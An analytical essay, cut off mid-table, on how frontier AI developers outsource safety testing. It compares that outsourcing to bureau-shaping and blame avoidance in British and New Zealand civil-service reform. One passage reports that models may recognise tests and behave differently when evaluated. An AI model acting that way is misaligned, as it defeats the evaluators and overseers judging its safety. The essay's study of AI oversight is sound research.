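# Outsourcing the safety evaluation of frontier AI models: bureau-shaping, accountability and the independence of evaluators

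## Who tests frontier AI models from outside, and what is in dispute?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop them and test them for danger before release. These companies have also begun to use outsiders for some of that testing, including security firms, non-profit groups, a global consultancy, and British and American government institutes. The outsiders mostly come by invitation, and safety testing depends on developers' willingness to work with them, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). American law has only begun to change that. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists an Illinois law that will require large developers to undergo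 a yearly independent audit from 2028. A California law of September 2026 lets evaluators apply for official status as "independent verification organizations" but does not require developers to hire them.

### What a safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation tests a model, its safeguards or its developer's practices for the risk of serious harm. One common test is capture the flag, a game borrowed from computer-security training. Testers hide a "flag", usually a short string of text, in a test computer system and give the model software tools to break in and find it. A program can mark the test by checking whether the model returns the right string. Success is worrying because a model that can break into the test system may be able to help someone break into a real one.

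In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute describes using quick automated tests extensively, alongside slower methods. In red teaming, experts spend time with a model trying to get harmful help from it. "Uplift" studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The automated tests take a few days to run and the most thorough round takes several weeks, so an evaluator who gets one week with a model cannot test it as thoroughly as one who gets six.

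None of these methods gives a conclusive result. The institute found that a model's scores can differ greatly between areas of hacking, so a poor score in one area is weak evidence about the others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds that reviewers have to ask whether a capture-the-flag exercise measures real offensive skill or only skill at puzzles. Evaluators told Axios that models can also recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave differently from how they would in use. The institute considered the science too young for an outside evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

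Developers fit these tests into a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023; OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. In the usual procedure, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, the developer's staff first test whether the model has reached a dangerous level of ability, for instance whether it could give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests those too, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It then publishes a system card, a report released with the model that includes its safety test results. The developer makes the release decision, which is whether to deploy the model, delay it, restrict it or stop. The Forum says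 outside assessment can complement the internal process but does not replace it. The developer therefore weighs an outsider's finding alongside other evidence.

### Four kinds of outside evaluator

Developers pay some outside evaluators as contractors. Holmes's *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired Irregular, a security start-up, to find out how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud. According to Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, the firm has raised $80 million from investors and has annual revenue in the millions, and OpenAI has cited its tests in the system cards of several models, including GPT-5. Irregular also helps build defences for the industry whose models it tests. Apollo Research (2026), which examined OpenAI's o1 model, is moving in a similar commercial direction. In January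 2026 it announced that it was leaving its charity-style sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It cited fast-growing demand for its evaluations and was setting up a separate team to develop safety products.

Other groups evaluate models but refuse payment from the developers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit funded mainly by donations, also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept what it calls significant amounts of free model access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen of its evaluations, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with the developer. METR did the other three without any company's involvement, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. The difference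 in access probably explains this pattern. The strongest American models are closed, which RUSI, a British security think tank, describes in *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) as meaning that outsiders can reach them only through controlled interfaces. A group that wants to test one of these models before release therefore needs the developer's permission, however the group is funded.

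Large consultancies are the newest outside evaluators. Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator in September 2026 (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red teaming and tests of safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in capacity for this work over five years. Accenture's staff are to be embedded evaluators, meaning that they work inside the developer with access to internal systems. Accenture is both a supplier to Anthropic and a major customer. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

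Government institutes also test frontier models, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department. Both are publicly funded. A state body can use secret intelligence, for example about who is trying to build a weapon, which a private firm normally cannot. Both institutes have tested Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits them with material improvements to the company's security. OpenAI also works with both. The four kinds of evaluator are not entirely separate, since the UK institute is one of METR's funders.

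Developers also want different things from outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum counts three kinds of work as third-party assessment: checking the developer's own work, studying the same question by different methods, and adding expertise or extra staff during a busy period. Extra staff do not give the public much more reason to believe a developer's safety claims, but a company can announce that it "works with external evaluators" without saying which service it bought.

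### Doing the work and answering for it

Accountability here means the duty to explain one's decisions to someone who can impose consequences. A company can outsource a task and keep that duty. For example, a hospital that sends blood samples to an outside laboratory still has to answer to the patient for the treatment it chooses based on the results.

When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it wrote that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability" and that, in its view, they make that accountability easier to check. It added that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. The statement makes clear who accepts the duty, but not to whom Anthropic must explain itself or what that person could do if the explanation were poor. It also cannot settle in advance whom the public would blame after an accident, which may not be Anthropic.

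### Five respects in which an evaluator can be independent

An evaluator that is a separate organisation can still depend on the developer for its contract, its information and its permission to speak. People often use "independent" to mean only that the evaluator is separate, which is too coarse to be useful. The tests below split independence into five parts, and a "yes" on any of them counts towards independence.

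| Respect | Test |
|---|---|
| Appointment | Does someone other than the developer choose the evaluator and decide whether it stays? |
| Payment | Would the evaluator's income be the same if the developer disliked its findings? |
| Access | Can the evaluator see what it needs, even where the developer would rather not show it? |
| Publication | Can the evaluator publish an unwelcome finding without the developer's consent? |
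| Effect of findings | Does a bad finding oblige the developer or a regulator to do something? |

Kalkar and colleagues think frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people read the results. They work for evaluation organisations and have a stake in their profession becoming larger and better protected, but the developers' own documents support much of their criticism.

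The fullest such document on payment and publication is OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and promises never to make payment depend on the result. This rules out the crudest kind of pressure but does not meet the payment test, because a firm that hopes for another contract still has a reason to please the client. The contract excerpts that OpenAI printed allow assessors to publish research only after OpenAI has reviewed it and approved it in writing. They also class the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract as confidential. OpenAI says that it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several assessors have published full reports under these rules, but the same rules would make it hard for an assessor whose report was never published to explain why.

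An evaluator can be independent in one respect but less so in another. METR takes no company's money, yet Anthropic had the right to veto or redact a review written for METR in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they had seen only the company's internal risk report. Sixteen days later METR published a study based on much deeper access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This time METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. Access and publication may well conflict in this way, because the more an evaluator sees, the more there is to redact.

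Outside evaluators have the least power over what happens as a result of their findings. OpenAI's preparation of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, is a fairly good example of voluntary practice. OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise its method for estimating the worst that a malicious user could do with the models. It changed the method in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. Readers can check that record, but OpenAI decided which recommendations to accept, and nobody could have overruled it.

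### The dispute

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot hold Anthropic in check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges concludes that presenting METR as a meaningful check is so suspicious that it "looks like an attempt to evade oversight". The evidence that METR is a weak check is solid, and much of it comes from METR. There is less evidence of an intent to evade oversight, since even a company that sincerely wanted outside scrutiny in 2026 would have found few other groups able to provide it.

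Developers point out that some of the information outsiders need to judge a model's safety could also help criminals or competitors, so a company cannot simply publish it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes showing this material to evaluators, who would report evidence and reasoned conclusions to everyone else. OpenAI argues that outsiders protect a company against confirming what it already believes. Both arguments are sound, though limited, and would hold even if the arrangement also suited the executives who chose it.

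Critics suspect that outside testing lets a developer's executives keep making the decisions without bearing the risk, while developers say it makes their claims checkable. A second question is how independent the evaluators can be in either case.

Patrick Dunleavy's bureau-shaping model, from political science, holds that senior government officials keep policy work for themselves and move delivery work, with its risks, to agencies and contractors. An AI executive who keeps the release decision but outsources the testing looks rather like such an official. This is only an analogy and needs testing, because AI companies are not created by statute, and their executives answer to investors rather than ministers. The comparison appears to be new in print, though an obscure precedent may exist. Writers on AI evaluation have drawn on other fields. Kalkar and colleagues borrow from financial services,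 education, public health and science. In a passage that Gyges quotes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likened embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

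## What does the bureau-shaping model claim about senior officials?

Dunleavy's bureau-shaping model began as a reply to the economist William Niskanen, who argued in a 1971 book that officials try to make their organisation's budget as large as possible, and that government grows too big as a result. Dunleavy set out to refute this sort of argument but ended up building a rival version of it, according to *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy* (Dollery and Hamburger, 1995). Dunleavy kept Niskanen's assumption that officials serve their own interests, but gave a different account of what those interests are.

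### Niskanen's budget-maximiser

Niskanen treated a bureau, meaning a government organisation funded by a grant, much as economists treat a business firm. Miller and Moe, two political scientists, point out that the head of a bureau seeks a bigger budget rather than a bigger profit, and that the bureau usually gets its money as a lump sum from the legislature rather than from sales. The bureau also has only one customer, the government body that funds it, which Niskanen called the sponsor, and the sponsor has no other supplier. The two bargain over a total amount of work for a total amount of money, so the sponsor never sees a price per unit.

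Niskanen argued that the head of a bureau wants its total budget to rise because salary, perks, reputation, power and patronage all tend to rise with it. He also thought a growing budget made any bureau easier to manage and to change, though he did not think a large bureau was easier to manage than a small one. The only limit in the model is that the bureau must be able to deliver what the sponsor expected for the money.

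An invented example shows how this leads to too much government. Suppose the first housing inspection of the year is worth £100 to the sponsor, each further inspection is worth £1 less than the one before, and every inspection costs £60. The sponsor does best with about 40 inspections, because any more would cost more than they are worth. An inspectorate that knows this can offer 80 inspections for £4,800, take it or leave it. They are worth roughly £4,800 in total, so the sponsor has no good reason to refuse. The sponsor then gains almost nothing from having an inspectorate, and the inspectorate is twice the size it should be. Dollery and Hamburger note that Niskanen's model also predicts that bureaus spend more than they need to on whatever they produce.

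### Who gains when a budget grows

Niskanen's bureau has a single decision-maker at the top, which real departments do not. In Dunleavy's *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985), a footnote cites a count of more than 800 people in the top three ranks of British central government in 1980, spread over forty-seven departments. When many people share control, a bigger budget becomes a collective good, which everyone in the bureau enjoys, including those who did nothing to get it. Dunleavy therefore applied to officials a test that earlier writers had applied to voters and to members of interest groups. An official who cares only about personal benefit will lobby for a bigger budget if

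*p × B > C*

where *B* is what that official gains if the budget rises, *p* is the probability that the official's own effort decides the matter, and *C* is the cost of the effort, which the official bears whether or not it works.

For a junior clerk, *B* may be large, since growth brings new posts and better chances of promotion, but *p* is close to zero. For a permanent secretary, the civil servant who heads a British department, *p* is much larger, but *B* is smaller because few promotions remain, and *C* is higher because senior officials have to argue for the money and defend it. The officials who would gain most from growth are therefore the least able to bring it about. Dunleavy expected senior officials to seek larger budgets up to some internal optimum and then to look for other ways of improving their working lives.

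Dunleavy also complained that Niskanen used "budget" in two senses. Niskanen mostly meant the money a bureau spends itself when he explained how agencies behave, but usually meant a much wider total when he explained why the state grows. Dunleavy's 1991 book, *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice*, separates four kinds of budget. Alter-Shaw (2001) describes them in detail in *Shaping the Bureau or Maximising the Budget?*, a doctoral thesis on reform in New Zealand.

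An invented housing department can illustrate all four budgets. Its core budget is the £300 million it spends on running itself, including wages, rent, computers and training. The bureau budget adds £500 million that the department pays to the private sector, for instance to building firms or as benefits to tenants, which brings the total to £800 million. The programme budget adds £1.2 billion that the department controls and answers for but hands to other public bodies, which makes £2 billion. The super-programme budget adds £1 billion that other public bodies, such as local councils, spend from their own funds under the department's policy or planning control, which makes £3 billion.

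How much an official gains from an extra £100 million depends on which part of the budget it enters. In the core budget it pays for more posts and promotions, which mostly benefit the lower and middle ranks. Senior officials gain more when the bureau budget grows, because payments to outside firms and groups bring them status, patronage and better relations with those groups. Even this gain is uncertain, since Dunleavy pointed out that a department with more to build may also depend more on its builders. Money passed on to other public bodies benefits officials least, because it attracts attention from ministers and the public and creates more work but does little for pay or perks.

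Readers of the model disagree about how much a senior official gains from the core budget. Oliver James, who applied the model to British social security in 1995, treats it as an important benefit, but says that a larger core budget makes its managers spend more time on personnel and overheads and leaves them less for policy. Alter-Shaw argues that senior officials want the core budget to be a large share of a small total, because it pays for the skilled analysts and training that good policy work needs. On both readings, a senior official can want some of the core budget's benefits without wanting a bigger budget in general, which is enough for Dunleavy's argument against Niskanen.

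### Different agencies, different temptations

Niskanen, like most economists who wrote about bureaucracy, pictured every bureau as a hierarchy that produces a service with its own staff. Dunleavy thought this described only one type of agency. He sorted agencies into five main types by what they do, which largely determines how their budgets divide.

| Agency type | What it does | Core budget compared with programme budget |
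|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Produces a service with its own staff | Large |
| Regulatory | Limits what people, firms or other bureaus may do | Most of the total, though the total can be small because those it regulates bear much of the cost |
| Transfer | Pays money to individuals or firms | Very small |
| Contracts | Draws up and manages contracts with private firms | Small |
| Control | Channels money to other public bodies | Small |

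Taxing, trading and servicing agencies are three further types. According to Dollery and Hamburger, the model predicts that officials will push hardest for bigger budgets where the core budget makes up most of the programme budget, as in delivery and regulatory agencies. By contrast, a transfer agency that wins an extra £1 billion for pensions has to pay nearly all of it to pensioners. Dunleavy still holds this view. The abstract of *The bureaucracy as an interest group* (Dunleavy, 2019) gives defence as a field where top officials may supply too much and welfare as one where they may create queues or cut budgets too far.

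Alter-Shaw points out that the list has no place for a ministry that only makes policy, although Dunleavy thinks senior officials would like to work somewhere roughly like that. Such a ministry spends most of its money on its own staff, just as a delivery agency does. Budget shares alone would therefore lead us to expect its officials to be keen on growth and no happier than the head of a large benefits office. Alter-Shaw replies that a policy ministry's budget is small in absolute terms and that senior officials enjoy its kind of work. That seems right, but it means that Dunleavy's claims about work, rather than the budget categories, have to explain what officials want.

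### What senior officials want instead

Dunleavy holds that senior officials who already have a satisfactory income care mainly about what their work is like. They prefer inventive work with long time horizons, broad discretion and little public visibility to routine work with short deadlines and close public scrutiny. They also prefer small units with few layers of hierarchy, able colleagues and friendly relations, and they want to be in the capital, near ministers and other useful contacts.

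Dunleavy calls the attractive tasks "staff" functions, after the army staff officers who plan and advise. "Line" functions are the work of running a service through a chain of command. In his model, senior officials would like to work in a "small, elite, collegial" bureau near the centre of power and to escape from one that is "heavily staffed, large budget but routine, conflictual and low-status".

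These preferences are assumptions, and Dunleavy gave little support for them. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, quote a complaint by the political scientist Vivien Lowndes that he presents the list as common knowledge in administrative sociology but cites none of the literature. This is a serious gap, because without the list to specify what *B* includes, the inequality *p × B > C* is compatible with almost any behaviour. Alter-Shaw mentions a New Zealand study that found public servants more motivated by chances to be creative than by material rewards. That finding doesn't show that officials prefer to avoid managing large services, since an official could find it creative to run a large hospital service well.

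### How officials reshape a bureau

Dunleavy expects ambitious officials who want better work to start by applying for better jobs. Once those opportunities run out, senior colleagues have a shared interest in changing their organisation. A free-rider problem could arise here too, since a pleasanter department is a collective good for everyone senior in it. But the group is much smaller. On the 1980 count it averaged about seventeen people a department, few enough for each to make a difference and to notice who was not helping.

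Dunleavy describes five strategies. Officials can reorganise the department internally, putting its resources into policy and research and confining routine work to separate units that top managers seldom deal with. They can change how people work, for example by spending less on routine processing and more on sophisticated systems for policy analysis, which also helps attract skilled recruits. They can redefine the department's relations with outside partners, such as the firms and client groups involved in a service. They can compete with other departments for attractive tasks, especially those that bring prestige or discretion and need a high proportion of senior staff.

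In Dunleavy's view, the most radical strategy is to get rid of unwanted work by load-shedding, hiving off and contracting out. Officials shed a task when they give it up for someone else to do. They hive it off when they move it to a separate public body. Later writers call this agencification when policy stays in the ministry, and Britain's Next Steps agencies, created from 1988, are the standard example. Officials contract a task out when they pay an outside organisation to do it. Each method lets senior officials accept a much smaller department and spend what is left of its core budget on planning and guidance, a change that Niskanen's official would treat as a defeat.

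Contracting out can send the interesting work to outsiders and leave an agency's own professionals with the paperwork, as a footnote in Dunleavy's 1985 article shows. In 1966–67, at the height of Britain's public housing boom, local councils' own architects designed only half of the new dwellings. Private architects designed 30 per cent and building contractors' architects 20 per cent. By 1973 the programme had halved, and the councils' architects were designing 75 per cent. In Birmingham they had spent the late 1960s drafting and supervising contracts, apart from some landscaping. By the mid-1970s they were again designing most of their department's housing. Outsourcing is therefore weak evidence of bureau-shaping unless one knows which tasks went out and which stayed.

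### A worked example

Suppose a senior official in the invented housing department has to choose between keeping its delivery arm of 5,000 people and turning that arm into a separate agency, which would leave the official in a policy unit of 100. The scale is realistic. Shaw's *Shaping Bureaucratic Reform Down-Under* records that New Zealand's Department of Social Welfare had 5,980 staff in June 1997 and that the policy ministry left in its place had fewer than 200 by late 1999.

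The points below are invented. They measure how much the official values each part of the job over a year. A year spent entirely on policy is worth 100 points, and a year spent entirely on managing delivery, or supervising an agency that does it, is worth 20.

| Part of the job | Keep the delivery arm | Move it to an agency |
|---|---|---|
| Policy work | 30% of the year: 30 points | 80% of the year: 80 points |
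| Managing or supervising delivery | 70% of the year: 14 points | 20% of the year: 4 points |
| Pay, status and patronage | 30 points | 20 points |
| Total | 74 points | 104 points |

Niskanen's official looks mainly at the third row and keeps the delivery arm, which scores 30 points to 20. Dunleavy's official counts all three rows and would gain 30 points from the move. But arguing for the change takes effort, and ministers may decide against it. Suppose the effort takes away 9 points and has a 50% chance of bringing about the change. The expected gain is half of 30, or 15 points, which exceeds the 9 points lost, so the official argues for the agency.

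Staff numbers affect the official's calculation only indirectly. A delivery arm of 5,000 people matters to the official because of the time it takes up and the standing it brings. Any one of four changes would stop the official from pushing for the move, if everything else stayed the same.

| What changes | Value in the example | The official stops pushing when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, status and patronage lost in the move | 10 points | more than 22 points |
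| Share of the year spent supervising the agency | 20% | more than 35% |
| Value of a full year of managing or supervising delivery | 20 points | more than 44 points |
| Chance that the official's effort decides the matter | 50% | less than 30% |

Reformers seem most likely to overlook the limit on supervision. If an agency needs constant watching, the official's time is taken up by the work that the move was supposed to remove. The limit on the value of managing delivery is also lower than one might expect. An official who values management at 45 points a year still likes policy more than twice as much, and would be better off after the move, but not by enough to justify the effort of arguing for it. Bureau-shaping therefore depends on senior officials strongly preferring policy work, and a mild preference may not lead to any change.

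### Is avoiding risk part of the model?

Risk avoidance seems to be largely a later interpretation of what Dunleavy wrote about bureau-shaping, although encyclopedia summaries usually list it among the model's main motives. According to these summaries, senior officials hand over delivery to agencies and contractors partly so that someone else is in charge when it goes wrong. This idea is plausible, and it makes the theory much more attractive to anyone who suspects AI companies of outsourcing safety tests to escape blame.

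Dunleavy's 1991 list of what officials like and dislike, which Alter-Shaw reproduces, does not include risk. The nearest item is visibility, where officials value work that the public does not see and dislike work that it watches closely. Officials are harder to blame when nobody notices them, so self-protection could be part of the motive. But Dunleavy lists visibility among the general features of policy and delivery work, alongside discretion and time horizons, and gives it no special weight. In the notes to his 1985 article, he mentions two drawbacks of budget growth, inertia inside the agency and dependence on outside firms. He treats the burden of lobbying for the money separately. In the abstract of his 2019 restatement, he attributes officials' differing motives to the structure of their agencies and does not mention risk.

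Dunleavy writes of officials who "export responsibility" for functions "inconsistent with" the type of agency they want. Out of context, "export responsibility" sounds like a phrase about blame, but these officials export work because it is the wrong kind, and Dunleavy does not require it to be dangerous.

The language of risk is easier to find in other writers' accounts. Alter-Shaw writes that dealings with outside providers expose a department to "political risk" if delivery fails, and that policy tasks carry few direct risks of this kind. In support, he cites a remark published in 1999 that one public failure can attract more publicity than a dozen successes. The remark appeared eight years after Dunleavy's book, which suggests that Alter-Shaw was adding to the model as well as summarising it. Marsh and colleagues say that officials reshape their bureaus partly "to protect themselves and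 their agencies", but they mean protection against cuts across the whole institution, which threaten an official's staff and policy time, rather than against a public inquiry.

Blame avoidance, as a motive, belongs to a separate theory from bureau-shaping, in which people arrange who does what so that someone else is criticised for a failure. Dunleavy may well have thought that officials dislike blame. Bureau-shaping can also transfer risk without anyone intending it, because some of the risks of delivery may move to an agency along with the work.

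The worked example shows how easily an observer could confuse the two. Suppose another official in the housing department enjoys running things, so that a year of managing or supervising delivery is worth 60 points instead of 20. Moving to an agency would then gain the official only 10 points. Half of that is 5, less than the 9 points of effort, so the official does not argue for an agency. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance each year of a delivery scandal that would take 100 points from whoever was blamed. If the agency's chief would take all the blame after the move, the official avoids an expected loss of 10 points, and the gain doubles to 20. Half of that is 10, more than the effort, so the official now argues for an agency. This official fears a scandal and the first was bored by delivery, but both back the same reform.

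Fear of a scandal can also give an official a reason to keep the work in the department. If the public would still blame the department for the agency's mistakes, the official would give up control over the work and still risk the blame. Suppose the first official, who finds delivery dull, faces the same 10% chance of a scandal before the move. If that official would still be blamed afterwards, the move is worth arguing for only if the chance of a scandal at the agency is below 22% a year.

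Researchers can tell the two motives apart by looking at tasks that are both interesting and risky. For example, assessing whether a new AI model could help someone build a weapon is absorbing work for a specialist, and a mistake could be disastrous. An executive who fits Dunleavy's description would want to keep that work inside the company and outsource routine automated tests. An executive who mainly feared blame would gladly let a respected outsider assess the weapons risk, and might not much care who ran the routine tests.

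## Did officials behave as the model says, and did delegation protect them from blame?

In February 1988 Margaret Thatcher's government adopted the Next Steps programme, which moved delivery work from British departments to executive agencies. An agency's chief executive runs a service, such as paying benefits or issuing passports, and must meet targets set by ministers. Policy stays with the minister and a smaller department. By the late 1990s roughly three-quarters of British civil servants worked in agencies or in units run on similar lines. The reform was very close to what senior officials would want under Dunleavy's model. He argued in his 1991 book that most senior civil servants had endorsed the government's strategy, many enthusiastically, though he did not mention the agencies by name.

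### What British officials remembered

Marsh and colleagues tested this claim by interviewing 77 current and former officials from the top three grades of the civil service between 1996 and 1998. The officials came from four departments, including the Home Office and the Department of Social Security. If Dunleavy was right, they should have preferred policy work to management, encouraged the creation of agencies, and ended up with more time for policy. The interviews gave little support to any of these predictions.

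None of the officials thought the initiative had come from the civil service. Peter Kemp, who ran the programme, was a senior official, but a former colleague attributed his power to the Prime Minister's full backing. Kemp recalled that Whitehall received the original report with "a dull thud". Departments then waited to see whether ministers were serious. The Department of Trade and Industry moved early because its Secretary of State, David Young, was keen on agencies. At Social Security, officials considered whether a token response would stop the minister pressing them, and decided that doing something big would be more expedient.

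An earlier attempt at reform supports the same conclusion. In 1968 the Fulton Committee, which reviewed the civil service, recommended separate units with clear responsibility for their own work. Little came of it, partly because officials resisted and partly because ministers did not insist. If officials' preferences drive this kind of reform, it is hard to see why they resisted it then and gave way twenty years later. Dunleavy expects officials to reshape their departments when they face cuts across the whole institution, as they did in the 1980s, which could explain the change. But the people Marsh and colleagues interviewed mostly remembered political pressure, and hardly any described a chance to protect their time for policy work.

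The officials also disagreed about which work they liked, with some preferring policy, some management and some a mixture. One very senior official rejected the distinction, saying that a permanent secretary's hardest management task is managing policymaking. Marsh and colleagues add that Dunleavy left out the "public service ethos", a shared sense of duty that led even officials who disliked the agencies to accept them once an elected government had decided. Civil servants are likely to describe themselves as dutiful, so I would not put much weight on their description alone, but the ethos helps to explain why officials who opposed the reform did so little to stop it.

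The evidence on outcomes fits Dunleavy's model least well. No interviewee thought permanent secretaries had gained a larger policy role since Next Steps, and more than 80% thought their management role had grown. One permanent secretary estimated that policy took up about half of his time before the reform and less than 30% after it, while management rose from about 20% to 30% and visits to agencies took another 10%. He said he welcomed the change because the department ran better. Another said getting the agencies to work together was now one of his biggest jobs. This problem is common outside Britain too. Dan reviewed studies of European agencies and found that 46% of the studies raised concerns about fragmentation, coordination or organisational stability.

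Economists often distrust interviews. Marsh and colleagues mention Milton Friedman's remark that asking businessmen to explain their decisions is about as useful as asking octogenarians why they have lived so long. This is some reason to doubt what officials said about their motives, because few people would tell an interviewer that they had reorganised a department to escape boring work. Their accounts of how they spent their days are less open to the objection.

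A better objection is that Next Steps was only one of several changes. Thatcher wanted top officials who would carry out decisions rather than debate them, and a review of senior management between 1994 and 1996 removed whole layers of staff. The Department of Trade and Industry lost 59 senior posts in two years, a cut of 27%. Much of the policy work went to officials several grades lower, who began to brief ministers directly. The people who gained the attractive work were therefore mostly too junior to have brought about the reform. Dunleavy had made much the same point against Niskanen's theory that officials seek larger budgets, arguing that larger budgets mainly benefit people who cannot secure them.

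Oliver James's 1995 study of the Department of Social Security is more favourable to Dunleavy. As Shaw reports it, James identified senior officials' wish to spend more time on policy as a key factor in Next Steps. James accepted that officials differ, but saw no need to model the differences if a simpler model explained enough. He also expected ambitious officials to tolerate a spell in an agency if it led to a policy post later. His 2003 book, *The Executive Agency Revolution in Whitehall*, compared bureau-shaping with the official view that agencies served the public interest.

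People from the same department told Marsh and colleagues in interviews that its permanent secretary, Ann Bowtell, spent most of her time on management and delivery. The two accounts are compatible if officials hoped for more policy work and did not get it. Marsh and colleagues accept that officials may have miscalculated in this way, though they think many suspected what would happen.

### Two New Zealand departments

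Shaw, who wrote his doctoral thesis under the name Alter-Shaw, was able to compare two departments that went through the same reform under the same ministers. In December 1996 the National and New Zealand First parties formed a coalition and agreed to merge the Department of Social Welfare's service for paying benefits with the Department of Labour's service for helping people find jobs. Shaw interviewed 22 ministers, chief executives and senior officials about what followed.

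Social Welfare's managers behaved much as Dunleavy would expect. They had openly wanted to shed delivery work, and in 1992 they had put each service into a self-contained unit that would be easy to detach. When the coalition planned a new work-for-benefits scheme for the long-term unemployed, they advised ministers to extend it to everyone of working age on benefits. This raised its coverage from 82,672 to 354,234 people and strengthened the case for a single new organisation to run it. Ministers agreed. The department lost its benefits service in October 1998 and its child protection work a year later, leaving a policy ministry of fewer than 200 people. The ministry's staff costs were 15.7% of the old department's two years earlier.

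The Department of Labour fought the merger throughout. Its leaders believed that policy advisers would give worse advice if they lost contact with the people running the employment service. They lost, and 1,294 of the department's 2,196 staff moved to the new organisation. Labour still did not become a policy ministry, since only 52 of its remaining 843 staff worked in its policy unit. Its core budget also fell from a third to just under a quarter of its programme budget, whereas Dunleavy would expect that share to rise as a department sheds delivery work.

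Labour's officials had opposed the change, but a researcher who saw only the staff numbers might have taken the case for half-finished bureau-shaping. Shaw found the officials' motives by looking at what they argued for before ministers decided.

Ministers also had more influence than Dunleavy's model allows. Senior Social Welfare officials conceded that they would probably have made no progress without the coalition agreement. Ministers then overruled both departments by making the new organisation a government department instead of a more independent public body. In April 2001 a different government announced, apparently without asking officials for advice, that it would merge the new organisation with the policy ministry, which would undo the separation Social Welfare had worked for. Shaw concludes that the model explains the motives of some senior officials and the shape of the department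 they left behind, but not why other officials wanted something else or why ministers decided as they did.

Shaw also cites a 1992 study of contracting out by Australian city councils, a case closer to the hiring of outside evaluators. Senior managers used competitive tendering to shed manual workers while adding supervisors and professionals. This fits Dunleavy's account well, although cost-cutting might have produced a similar pattern.

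### Avoiding blame

One Home Office official gave Marsh and colleagues a different explanation of why the Prison Service became an agency. Douglas Hurd, Home Secretary until 1989, was not interested in the idea. His successor, David Waddington, suffered politically from a riot at Strangeways prison in Manchester. The next Home Secretary, Kenneth Baker, saw agency status as a chance to distance himself from an organisation that could ruin his career. Career civil servants in the Home Office disliked the plan because they regarded prisons as part of their core work and wanted to keep holding jobs there. If this one person's recollection is right, the minister wanted the reform because he feared blame, and civil servants opposed a reform that, on Dunleavy's account, they should have wanted.

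Political scientists have a separate theory about this motive. R. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, trace the idea back to Machiavelli, who advised princes to delegate unpopular measures and grant favours themselves. They also quote Morris Fiorina, who argued in 1982 that legislators who give a regulator a general mandate can "avoid or at least disguise their responsibility" for what it decides. They found a similar practice in business, where a consultancy advertised temporary chief executives who would make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leader could start without resentment from staff.

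Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) sorts ways of avoiding blame into three groups. Presentational strategies concern what people say, including excuses, spin and well-timed silence. Agency strategies concern who is formally responsible, and include delegation, partnerships and contracting out. "Agency" here means being the one who acts, so the term covers much more than executive agencies. Policy strategies concern what an organisation does, such as following a rigid procedure or withdrawing a risky service. A hospital manager worried about botched operations could prepare a good explanation, pay another hospital to operate, or make surgeons follow a checklist. The three strategies can be combined.

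People can back the same reform because they fear criticism or because they want better work, but timing can help to distinguish these motives. Someone who fears blame has most reason to act after a scandal or when one seems likely, whereas the official in Dunleavy's model would gain from the reform even if nothing went wrong. Baker's interest in agency status after Strangeways looks like blame avoidance, while Social Welfare's preparations, made years before the coalition offered an opening, look more like bureau-shaping.

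Officials who delegate to reshape their bureau only need to get rid of the work, but delegation also protects them from blame only if other people believe that responsibility moved with the work, which they may not.

### Delegating an unfair choice

Bartling and Fischbacher ran a laboratory experiment to test whether people believe this. Students in Zurich played for money in anonymous groups of four, each with one player A, one player B and two players C. A controlled 20 points. A fair division gave everyone 5 points, while an unfair one gave A and B 9 each and the two Cs 1 each. A could choose either division or hand the choice to B, who could not refuse. One C, chosen at random, could then give up a point to take up to 7 points in total from the others. B had no more knowledge, skill or time than A, so the usual good reasons for delegating did not apply.

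| What happened | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---:|---:|
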